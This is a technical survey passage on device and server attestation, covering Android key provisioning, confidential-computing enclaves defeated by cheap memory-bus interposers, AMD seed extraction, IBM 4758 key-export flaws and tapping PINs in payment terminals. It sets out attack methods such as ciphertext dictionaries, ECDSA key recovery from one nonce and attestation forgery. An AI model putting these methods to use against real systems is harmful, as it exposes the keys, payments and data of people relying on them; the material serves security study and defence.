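Revocation deals with a leak after it has happened, but remote key provisioning, which Google announced in March 2022, removes the secret that manufacturers were leaking. Bires (2022) describes how it works in *Upgrading Android Attestation*. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends Google only the public half. Once the phone is online, it creates attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent private key. Google issues certificates that generally last up to two months, and the phone then requests new ones.

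Each app receives a different attestation key, so apps cannot use the keys to recognise a phone. Google splits the work between servers so that the server that identifies a phone does not see its new attestation keys. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) notes that a certificate signed with either a shared factory key or a remotely issued one does not identify the device. Remote provisioning keeps the privacy that phones get when a large batch shares one key, while letting Google revoke one phone's key without affecting others. Google can also stop issuing certificates to phones whose software it knows is compromised.

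Bires expected remote provisioning to become compulsory with Android 13, but only phones that launch with Android 16 rely on it exclusively. Older phones still use factory keys, which can leak, and services must continue to accept those keys if they want to keep customers with older phones. Guardsquare warns that remotely provisioned keys can still be misused, because a flaw in a phone's start-up software can cause the hardware to sign a false report.

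Google made its verdicts stricter in May 2025, a change it had announced the previous December (Google, 2024). On Android 13 and later, every device verdict now requires evidence from the secure hardware, and the strong verdict also requires a recent security update. Google estimated that about 14.5% fewer responses would reach the strong level and about 0.4% fewer would reach the device level. Most of the loss at the strong level therefore probably came from phones with old updates, whose owners had not necessarily modified them. Microsoft's Intune, which companies use to manage staff phones, was to enforce the new strong verdict by 30 September 2025, according to *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* (Bennett, 2025).

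Google also lowers verdicts automatically when it sees signs of key compromise or excessive activity. If a phone cannot provide hardware evidence, Google can issue a temporary verdict based on other signals. This may spare some innocent owners, but it relies on weaker evidence.

In February 2026 Google introduced a new root certificate. Since 10 April, phones that receive keys remotely have used only the new root (Bayton, *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*). Phones with factory keys cannot switch, so services have to trust both roots and keep checking the old keys for revocation.

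The new root uses P-384, a widely used elliptic curve for digital signatures, but the Android Open Source Project specifies the smaller P-256 curve for the certificates issued to phones. The use of P-256 became a concern after the AI companies' warning about cryptography in December 2026. Anyone able to forge P-256 signatures could fake an attestation without extracting a key from a phone. Simons (2026) reports in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security* that Chrome will show warnings from March 2027 for websites whose certificates depend on a P-256 authority. Google plans to add a post-quantum key for attestation but has given no date.

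### Secure systems that fail the check

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android that people install mainly on Google's Pixel phones. A phone running it can have a locked bootloader and verify the whole system at start-up, but it uses GrapheneOS's key, so its boot state is yellow. The phone fails Play Integrity's device verdict, which requires a certified manufacturer's system. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that Google is enforcing its licensing terms under the guise of security.

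The rules for older phones support part of this complaint. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, confirms that a phone running Android 12 or earlier can get the strong verdict without recent security patches. A phone without those patches can thus pass while a fully patched one running GrapheneOS fails. GrapheneOS's broader claim to be much more secure than any system Google permits is its own assessment, but the inconsistency doesn't depend on that claim.

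Several services have blocked these users. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) lists Volkswagen's car-control app and the Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet among them. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) describes customer reports that the bank's app still shows their accounts but intermittently blocks payments through Wero, a European payment service. Horne's *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS has accused Revolut of blocking GrapheneOS users while supporting Android 9, released in 2018.

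Google replies that Play Integrity blocks nobody and that developers choose how to use its verdicts. Certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests, and Google says it cannot vouch for the security of others. This is a reasonable account of its role when a bank makes the decision, but it doesn't cover Google Wallet, where Google itself refuses contactless payments on phones with alternative operating systems. Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024) reported that some people at Google were open to certifying these systems, but that too few people used them to justify the effort.

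Developers can already make an exception without Google's help. GrapheneOS publishes the hashes of its verification keys, and a bank that reads the hardware certificates directly can accept a phone in the yellow boot state if its key hash is on that list. The bank would have to update the list for new phones and decide which systems to trust, both of which Play Integrity otherwise does for it. Direct attestation also lets a service remember a phone's key and require the same key next time, so an attacker could not impersonate that phone with a key leaked from another one.

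*Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* (Johannsen, 2026) describes a plan by Volla, Murena, iodé and other makers of alternative systems to share the work of approval. Banks could use their common standard in place of Google's verdict. GrapheneOS has rejected the scheme as another central gatekeeper that would let its founders approve their own products and exclude competitors.

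## Server enclaves: attestation keys and the memory bus

Just as a bank checks a customer's phone to guard against the customer, a company that rents a cloud server has to consider the server's operator, who has physical possession of the machine while it processes the company's data. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors to restrict the operator, who can start and stop the company's program but should not be able to read its data or change what it does. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory, and remote attestation assures the company that both protections are on. The industry calls this confidential computing.

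In 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open the server's case can defeat these protections with less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD replied that they had not set out to prevent such attacks. That is a fair answer for a server in a guarded data centre, but some services rely on the technology to protect them from the machine's owner, who can open the case.

### Isolation inside the processor, encryption outside it

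Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a selected part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The operator controls the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, so the processor has to treat the hypervisor as hostile.

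Data is unencrypted inside the processor, where access checks keep other software away from it. SGX encrypts every enclave with the same key and relies on these checks to keep enclaves apart, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). TDX instead gives each virtual machine its own key. According to Intel (2026), the processor also marks each 64-byte line of memory that a protected virtual machine has written. A hypervisor that tries to read a marked line receives a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data.

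AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, say this table stops a hypervisor from rearranging a customer's memory or putting back old data, which AMD's earlier designs allowed. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, manages the encryption keys and signs the attestations.

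The processor sends data to the memory modules over the memory bus, a set of wires on the motherboard. Access checks inside the processor cannot stop anyone from reading those wires, so only encryption can keep the data secret there.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

Intel sets a random root key in each processor's fuses, which are circuits designed to be written only once, and keeps a copy. Both Intel and the processor can derive the same signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from this root key, and Intel publishes a certificate for the public half of the PCK. Intel's copies of the root keys are therefore as sensitive as the SIM card keys that GCHQ took from Gemalto. A server with several processors instead generates shared root keys at random, and Intel issues certificates after the server is registered.

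One Intel enclave creates an attestation key and signs reports with it, and another uses the PCK to certify that key. The customer follows the certificates back to Intel, much as with a quote from a PC's TPM. TDX uses the same certifying enclave as SGX, so anyone who obtains a server's PCK can forge reports for both. The two Intel enclaves keep their working data in the server's main memory, encrypted in the same way as a customer's data.

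AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version. In AMD's earlier designs each chip had one fixed key, so an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports that claimed the newest version. SEV-SNP starts from a secret root seed in the fuses and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware with version number v receives a value computed from sᵥ, and the chip derives its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from that value. Someone who breaks into version 5 can compute the values for versions 4 and below, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the value for version 6. An update therefore restores trust in a chip whose old firmware had a flaw, provided the root seed is still secret. The full scheme repeats this chain for several layers of firmware.

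### Giving up freshness to protect more memory

The first version of SGX, made for PCs, had stronger memory protection than the server processors that followed. The processor kept a counter for protected data and increased it with every write. It also stored an authentication code, calculated from the data and the counter, and rejected any data whose code did not match. These checks provided integrity, by detecting altered data, and freshness, by detecting old copies put back in memory. The processor could not hold all the counters, so most were stored in memory and protected by further counters, forming a tree whose top level stayed on the chip.

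Each level of the tree required another memory access. Johnson and colleagues explain that adding a level multiplied the protected area by eight, while adding storage on the chip enlarged it only in proportion. Developers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel aimed to increase the protected area from 512 MB to 1 TB. With the same storage on the chip, that 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels.

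Intel removed the tree and adopted AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that takes the memory address into account but uses no counter. AMD uses a closely related method. Johnson and colleagues compared the old and new versions of SGX, and found that both stopped software from reading, altering or replaying protected memory. They differed against someone with physical access:

| Physical attack on memory | Original SGX | Server SGX |
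|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected |
| Putting back old data | Protected | Not protected |

Without the tree, Intel needed another defence against aliases, pairs of addresses that refer to the same memory location. Hostile software could use an alias to reach protected data through an unprotected address. Intel marked SGX data with a spare bit in the memory and had firmware check for aliases when the server started.

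### What equal ciphertexts reveal

Suppose a program in an enclave approves or rejects loan applications and always writes its decision to the same address. The table shows invented codes for the encrypted decision, first without a counter and then with one.

| Application | Decision | Encrypted without a counter | Encrypted with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | 7C | 7C |
| 2 | Approve | E1 | 3A |
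| 3 | Refuse | 7C | 95 |
| 4 | Refuse | 7C | D0 |
| 5 | Approve | E1 | 48 |

If the encryption uses no counter, an observer on the memory bus can see that applications 1, 3 and 4 had the same outcome, even without the encryption key. If the observer submitted application 1 and was refused, they can then read the rest of the column. With a counter, every code is different, so the observer cannot learn anything about the outcomes from the column.

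Intel (2025) calls AES-XTS a codebook for this reason. The observer has to build a separate dictionary for the 16-byte block at each address, and start again when the key changes. A programmer can add random padding to the data, but Intel warns that padding chosen once only makes the dictionary larger. The padding has to change at every write, which takes up more memory.

The same weakness can expose a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a fresh secret number k. Software often calculates with k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table, and the encrypted traffic can show which entry it picked. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

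s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n.

Here z comes from the hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to find d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n, so watching one signature can be enough. Careful programmers write such code to take the same time whatever k is, but that does not change the values it reads from memory.

The lack of freshness matters particularly for usage limits. If an enclave may run 100 jobs and keeps the number remaining in memory, the machine's holder can let it run 60 jobs, then replace the encrypted 40 with the encrypted 100 recorded at the start. The old value decrypts correctly, so the program cannot detect the change. To protect the counter from this attack, a designer has to keep it inside the processor or on a remote server.

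### Three cheap interposers

Reading a memory bus once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recovered patterns of memory use by watching the bus addresses, which SGX did not encrypt (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues, citing that paper, put the equipment cost at about $170,000. Projects that relied on TEEs often treated such costs as a reason not to worry about such attacks.

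Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 removed that reassurance. Each used an interposer between a memory module and its socket.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects addresses | Reads traffic | Reads traffic |
| Systems attacked | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
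| Main result | Access to protected memory | SGX attestation key | Intel PCK; a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |

A team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Leuven researchers had created aliases in 2024 by making a memory module overstate its size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so a check at start-up cannot detect it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that it turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch" and silently redirects addresses.

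The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads encrypted traffic and builds a dictionary from it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made of second-hand electronics. Briefly's summary of that report, published under the same title, puts the time needed to extract the key at 45 minutes.

Many of the same researchers then extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and used outdated measuring equipment that was not designed for the purpose. They also needed control of the server's operating system, but a server's owner already has that control, and SGX and TDX are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, according to press coverage quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

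The researchers attacked a fully patched Intel server that Intel's checks rated as up to date. They recovered its PCK from the certifying enclave by observing a single signature. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered the private key of a program running in a protected virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the data crossing the memory bus.

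The AMD result is narrower because AMD's attestation key stays in the secure processor. An attacker who gets a customer's key through TEE.fail can impersonate that customer's program, whereas an attacker with Intel's PCK can certify new attestation keys at will.

### What a stolen key can vouch for

Someone with a stolen PCK can run any program unprotected on any computer and sign a report stating that it is running inside SGX or TDX. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this allows "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". A verifier has no obvious reason to reject the report, since the certificates are genuine and describe an up-to-date machine.

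Chuang and colleagues tried this on services in use. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars each month and uses TDX so that users need not trust its operators. The researchers showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts. The network, valued at $57 million, gives every participating server the same master key, repeating the mistake of the pay-TV companies that put one universal key in every card. The researchers took a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

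Revoking one PCK affects only the server it came from, so it is far less disruptive than revoking an Android key shared by 100,000 phones. But someone must first notice that the key was stolen. Unlike Google, Intel may never see the same key used in several places, because cloud operators commonly store Intel's certificates locally so that their machines can attest without contacting Intel. A thief who keeps the theft secret could therefore use the key for a long time, and each additional fake machine would cost almost nothing.

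### Why a GPU's report depends on the processor beside it

Many AI workloads run mainly on a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode, in which the GPU uses its own key, certified by Nvidia, to sign a report on its identity and firmware. A customer's program still starts in a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Software in that virtual machine requests the report, checks it, and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU before sending any data.

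The GPU can attest to itself, but its report does not prove which computer it is plugged into or whether the software communicating with it is protected. The customer depends on the main processor's attestation for both. If the main processor's report is false, the software that was supposed to check the GPU may not be genuine either.

Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence with a forged TDX report. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting any key from the GPU. This was Parno's cuckoo attack with a GPU in place of a TPM. Two applications accepted the result, one of them a front end for a language model, while their workloads ran with no TEE protection. Both used dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software inside TDX.

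### The vendors' threat model

Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that AES-XTS was never meant to stop such attacks. It declined to issue a CVE, the identifier the industry uses to track a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this response to DDR5 servers, including the Xeon 6 generation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

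Intel had published the limitation four years earlier, in the comparison by Johnson and colleagues, but its other documents were more optimistic. In a 2021 white paper, Intel said that TDX helped against limited forms of physical attack, including capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents, and expressly excluded only replay. A buyer could reasonably have concluded that TDX offered some protection against an interposer.

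The vendors' position works best for a customer of a large cloud provider. Guards and locked cages keep most people away from the hardware, and the TEE protects against a hacked hypervisor or an administrator working remotely. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds that a large provider would probably lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This assumption is plausible for ordinary business data, but weaker where a government can compel the provider or the data is worth more than the provider's reputation.

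Excluding physical attacks is unsafe for networks that anyone may join with a server at home. Such a network uses attestation to admit machines whose owners it doesn't know, and any of those owners could attach an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues describe a related problem for customers of an online bank or an AI service. The operator knows where its machines are, but customers have no technical way to find out, so they can't judge whether excluding physical attacks is safe for them.

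Johnson and colleagues presented the technology as a way for hosts to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". That promise covers the host's software, but the host also has physical access to the machine. To enforce a usage limit on the machine's owner, SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP would have to resist an attacker with that access, whom their makers excluded from the threat model.

### A software attack on AMD's root seed

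AMD cannot give the same answer to an attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026. The attack extracts the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, without anyone opening the case. Researchers had obtained such secrets in 2021 through fault injection, which required physical access. The new attack requires only an administrator's control of the server and its firmware, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from an administrator with that control.

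The attack combines two weaknesses. The first is a flaw in the secure processor's permanent start-up code that lets someone run unauthorised code on an old firmware version. AMD acknowledged this flaw in 2021 but published no technical details. The second is in the fuses, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. Shen and Qin found that being able to write to the fuses was enough to learn the seed.

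An attacker who has a chip's seed can calculate every value in the hash chain and sign a report for any firmware version. AMD normally responds to a flaw, as it did after several earlier attacks on SEV-SNP, by issuing firmware with a higher version number so that a chip's old signing keys no longer count as current. New firmware cannot restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, because the attacker can compute the new key too.

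Shen and Qin reported the start-up flaw in January 2026 and the fuse weakness in April. AMD asked them to delay disclosure until 12 May, then issued a security brief on the start-up flaw. The remedies Shen and Qin propose mostly change the start-up code or the fuse hardware, which would protect future processors but not chips already in use. A cautious verifier could refuse all Milan processors, but it would also reject servers that nobody has attacked.

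### Tying a report to a known data centre

The memory weakness will probably last for years. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the encryption engine in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and notes that Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX, which encrypted data differently on every write.

Intel offers an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. It stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory, which helps against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. But the mode has no freshness check, and equal data at one address still produces equal ciphertext, so it does not prevent the dictionary that TEE.fail relies on. Intel also acknowledges a possible attack, reported by the security company Fortanix, in which a more capable interposer replays old data.

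Most proposals since then leave the memory unchanged and try to prove that a trusted party holds the machine. Sakurai's proposal uses the unique identifier that each processor includes in its attestation or certificates. A data-centre operator signs a certificate for the identifier of every processor it guards. The customer checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the processor's identifier matches one of the operator's certificates. In tests on Intel systems this added about five milliseconds.

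The match still works if an attacker steals a PCK from a server at home. The attacker can forge any report, but Intel's certificate for that PCK identifies the chip it came from, and that chip is not on the data centre's list. The scheme relies on nobody being able to physically attack the listed machines. If someone steals a key from one of them, perhaps during delivery or after a sale, forged reports will pass until the operator revokes the certificate.

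*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a similar scheme that Intel is developing. A signed endorsement links one server to a named owner for a fixed period. Intel's tool sets this period to five years by default, although the draft recommends keeping it short because the endorsement has no built-in way to be revoked. If an owner sold a server after two years, its endorsement could remain valid for another three unless the verifier learned of the sale some other way. AMD already lets a registered cloud provider sign attestations with a key that identifies the provider, but Sakurai finds no clear route for other organisations to obtain one.

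Rezabek and colleagues use a second root of trust. Their design, built on Google Cloud, combines a TDX report with a quote from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider, and checks that both describe the same virtual machine on the same server. The check guards against an attacker who combines a report from one computer with a quote from another, but the design takes longer and adds the TPM's own weaknesses. Sakurai cites their measurements of about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical one.

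The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processor identifiers and their verified locations. Evidence of a location can include a member's visit to the machine or a tamper-evident radio beacon, and a majority of members must approve each new entry. Sakurai considers this more costly than letting each organisation sign for its own machines.

That extra cost is easier to justify when the owner is the suspected adversary. An owner who wants to break a usage limit could endorse its own server, so the party that set the limit needs evidence from someone independent. A single visit isn't enough, because the owner could later move the server to a place where nobody is watching, and the processor's identifier would stay the same.

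## Modules that erase their keys: the IBM 4758 and payment terminals

A self-wiping module is a sealed unit that erases its secrets when someone attacks its enclosure. Its design assumes that an adversary may have physical possession of it, whereas Intel and AMD left physical attacks out of their threat model. Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in such modules. The module restricts the keys to use inside it, through commands that its software allows, so even the bank's own staff cannot take a key out.

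The IBM 4758, which went on sale in August 1997, is the best-documented example. It is a card that plugs into a server and contains a complete small computer. By late 2001 nobody had published a way through its enclosure, but two researchers had obtained its banking keys by sending it commands it was designed to accept.

### Wrapping a computer in an alarm

The first bank security modules were metal boxes with a switch that cut the power when the lid was opened, erasing the keys from memory. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes the attacks and defences that followed. Attackers could drill through the lid, so makers added light and tilt sensors. They later set the electronics in epoxy resin, but someone alone with the module for a few minutes could scrape the resin away with a knife and attach a probe. IBM then wound thin wire around a module before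 adding the resin, so that anyone cutting in would probably break the wire and trigger erasure.

The 4758 replaced the wire with flexible sheets carrying several layers of fine conducting lines. Smith and Weingart explain in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1998) that a circuit monitors the lines for breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and contact between layers. The lines contain no metal and closely resemble the surrounding resin, so an intruder would struggle to find them or to remove the resin without damaging them. IBM wrapped the sheets around the computer like gift paper and ran a thin, flat cable out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole. It then embedded the package in resin and put a metal shield around it.

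The batteries sit outside the sealed part. Anderson notes that this left nothing inside to service, which ended the old attack by engineers who came to change the battery.

Smith and Weingart decided against relying on seals because they feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacks the card usually cannot examine it forensically, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill, but may not want to be liable for a modification it misses.

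### Erasing faster than an attacker can read

The 4758 keeps its keys in static memory (SRAM), which a small battery powers when the server is off. When a sensor detects an attack, a circuit connects the memory's power supply to ground and isolates the memory's other wires, since current entering through them could preserve the data. The designers did not rely on overwriting the keys because they could not guarantee enough energy for that in every kind of attack, according to Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. Grounding the supply also works if the attacker has already disabled the processor.

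The data does not vanish at once, so erasure is a race. The module wins only if

detection time + fading time < time the attacker needs to reach the memory and restore its power.

Each memory cell stores a bit as a voltage, which leaks away after the power goes. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, approximate the fading time as

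t ≈ CΔV / I,

where C is the cell's capacitance, ΔV is the voltage it must lose and I is the leakage current. Cold reduces the leakage steeply. The researchers stored a picture in a microcontroller's memory and cut the power for longer and longer periods. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and had gone after 45. At −25°C it was almost intact after 600.

An attacker could therefore freeze a module before cutting into it. The 4758 prevents this by erasing its keys when the temperature falls below a set level, while they still fade quickly. Other sensors and precautions deal with conditions that could preserve the keys or make the processor misbehave:

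| Condition | Danger | What the 4758 does |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Memory keeps its data without power | Erases the keys |
| Ionising radiation | Memory keeps its data; circuits may fail | Erases the keys |
| Voltage too high | The processor makes exploitable errors | Erases the keys |
| Voltage too low | The processor makes exploitable errors | Holds the processor in reset |
| Irregular clock signal | The processor makes exploitable errors | Generates its own clock |
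| Heat | Errors, then damage | Resets the processor; erases the keys at higher temperatures |
| The same data stored for years | The data leaves a lasting imprint | Inverts the stored bits periodically |

In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, Skorobogatov (2002) tested eight commercial chips and found that designers could no longer rely on their usual threshold of −20°C, below which memory was thought to keep data dangerously long after losing power. At 24°C, the chips kept data for between 12 milliseconds and 3.5 seconds with the supply grounded, and for up to 13.1 seconds with it disconnected. Chips that drew less current held data longer. Designers therefore have to test the particular memory chip before trusting a temperature threshold. The tested chips were ordinary ones from a distributor, so the results are not evidence of a fault in the 4758.

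Losing a few bits of a key is not enough. Suppose an attacker recovers 90% of a 128-bit key, leaving 13 wrong bits in unknown positions. The number of candidates is

C(128, 13) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁷.

Skorobogatov imagines 10,000 computers that each try a billion keys a second and would finish the search in about six hours. If only 80% of the key's bits are right, there are C(128, 25) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ candidates, and the search would take roughly 800,000 years. The memory therefore has to corrupt at least a fifth of the key's bits before the attacker can read it.

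Newer chips may help the defender. Hoque and colleagues compared three memory chips and found that those with smaller transistors lost their data sooner. But modern processors often have several separate power supplies on one chip, and *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that uses this separation to keep on-chip memory powered and recover its secrets without cooling.

### Proving which software is inside

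Because an attack destroys the module's keys, the module can use one of them to prove that nobody has opened it. Each 4758 generated its own key pair and kept the private key in the erasable memory, and IBM signed a certificate for the public key. A later signature from the private key is evidence that the enclosure is intact, as long as the key was secret to begin with and the software has not leaked it. The keys were generated at the factory so that nobody could alter a card before it had keys to erase. This meant the cards had to stay within a safe temperature range until they reached the customer.

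The signature must also identify the software. If every version used the same private key, a malicious update could sign messages in the name of the version it replaced. When someone updates the 4758's basic control software, the module creates a new key pair. It uses the old private key to sign a certificate that names the new version and contains the new public key, then deletes the old private key. A verifier follows these certificates back to the factory and can refuse any version it doesn't trust. Smith and Weingart planned the same arrangement for the operating system and applications, but in 1998 IBM had implemented it only for the lowest level of software.

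AMD's versioned keys address the same problem, but they all come from one permanent seed, which is why Shen and Qin's attack was so damaging. A 4758 has no such seed from which to calculate future keys.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels require

Buyers usually judge these modules by a US government standard, now in its third version. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), also called FIPS 140-3, covers software, operator logins and physical protection, among other areas. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The physical requirements rise through four levels, which atsec (2019), a testing company, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarise:

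| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with tamper response at covers and doors; protection against probing through openings; protection against, or testing under, abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Tamper response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and fault injection |

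Away from its doors, a Level 3 module can be protected from drilling only by a hard wall, while a Level 4 module's wall must detect the drilling.

The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, under the standard's original version. Its testing laboratory could try any physical attack it chose. Taken literally, the rules required the card to detect every hole, however small, which no laboratory could test. According to Smith and colleagues, IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated a specification based on the best penetration tools of the day. A Level 4 certificate is therefore strong evidence that a module resists the attacks known when it was tested, but weaker evidence that it resists tools invented since.

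Many of the strongest certificates are now old. NIST scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, according to its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The IBM 4770, a descendant of the 4758, earned Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, and its certificate expires on 21 September 2026 (*Certificate #4558*). The certificate of another descendant, the 4767, had already expired (*Certificate #3164*). Certificates move to the list because of their age, and agencies may keep the modules in existing systems.

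Under the new version, FIPS 140-3, recent bank-style modules have reached Level 3, including those described in Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* and Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3*. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has reached Level 2. That level does not require the chip to react to an attack.

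### Keys that left through permitted commands

Banks commonly ran an IBM program called the Common Cryptographic Architecture on the 4758 to manage the keys for their cash machines. The program was supposed to prevent any one employee from learning a key. When a branch needed a new key, two security officers each brought and typed in half of it, and the halves were combined inside the module.

The program could also export a key, but only after encrypting it with another key that the module held. This was safe as long as nobody knew the second key. In 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond found a way for an insider to learn it. According to the University of Cambridge account, the weakness came from the program's rules for creating and combining keys, which let one person give a trusted role to a key whose value could be discovered. Some of the keys involved used DES, an old cipher whose keys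 are short enough for a cheap machine to find by trial and error.

The attack needed about 20 minutes alone with the module, one employee's permission to combine key parts, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. According to the University of Cambridge, it could extract every DES and triple-DES key the program held. The mesh and sensors had nothing to detect because nobody touched the enclosure. Attestation would not have helped either, since the module was running IBM's genuine program. IBM had prepared a formal mathematical proof for its Level 4 certificate, but the proof covered the software that configured the card and loaded programs, not the banking program that ran on top of it.

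IBM released a corrected version in February 2002. It separated entering a key from checking it, so that no single person could corrupt a key, and it restricted which keys could protect an export. It also included settings that turned the corrections off, for banks that wanted the new version for other reasons, so a bank could install the update and still be exposed.

A seller or government that puts a usage limit inside such a module faces the same risk. The enclosure stops people from changing the rules or reading the keys, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting badly written rules. A flaw in the rules also exists in every module that runs them, so repeating the attack takes little effort. However, the defender can correct the rules in modules already in use with an update, which is rarely possible for a gap in the mesh.

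### Payment terminals with gaps beside the mesh

A bank can spend thousands on a module for its data centre, but a shop's card terminal has to be cheap. Shopkeepers, their staff and customers all handle it, and any of them may want to copy cards. The limit on the terminal is that it may use a customer's PIN and card details for a payment but must not disclose them to its owner.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two payment terminals widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each and examined them in *Thinking inside the box* (2008). The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, a sensor mesh across one layer of its circuit board, and a processor wrapped in more mesh and set in resin. The Dione had fused plastic joints, and its processor and keypad shared one block of resin. Both protected the bank's cryptographic keys fairly well.

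The terminal sent the customer's PIN to the card unencrypted, over a connection that lay partly outside the protected area. In the Ingenico, an attacker could reach this connection from a compartment that shopkeepers could open but cardholders could not see into. The back of the Dione had no sensors to detect drilling. The researchers tapped the connections with a bent paperclip and a needle, and neither terminal detected the taps. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

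Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. Visa's rules offered several ways to pass, such as showing that an attacker would need more than ten hours or $25,000 to insert a device that stole PINs. The attack took minutes, after some practice, and cost almost nothing. It gave a criminal enough information to copy the card's magnetic strip and withdraw cash in countries where cash machines still accepted magnetic strips.

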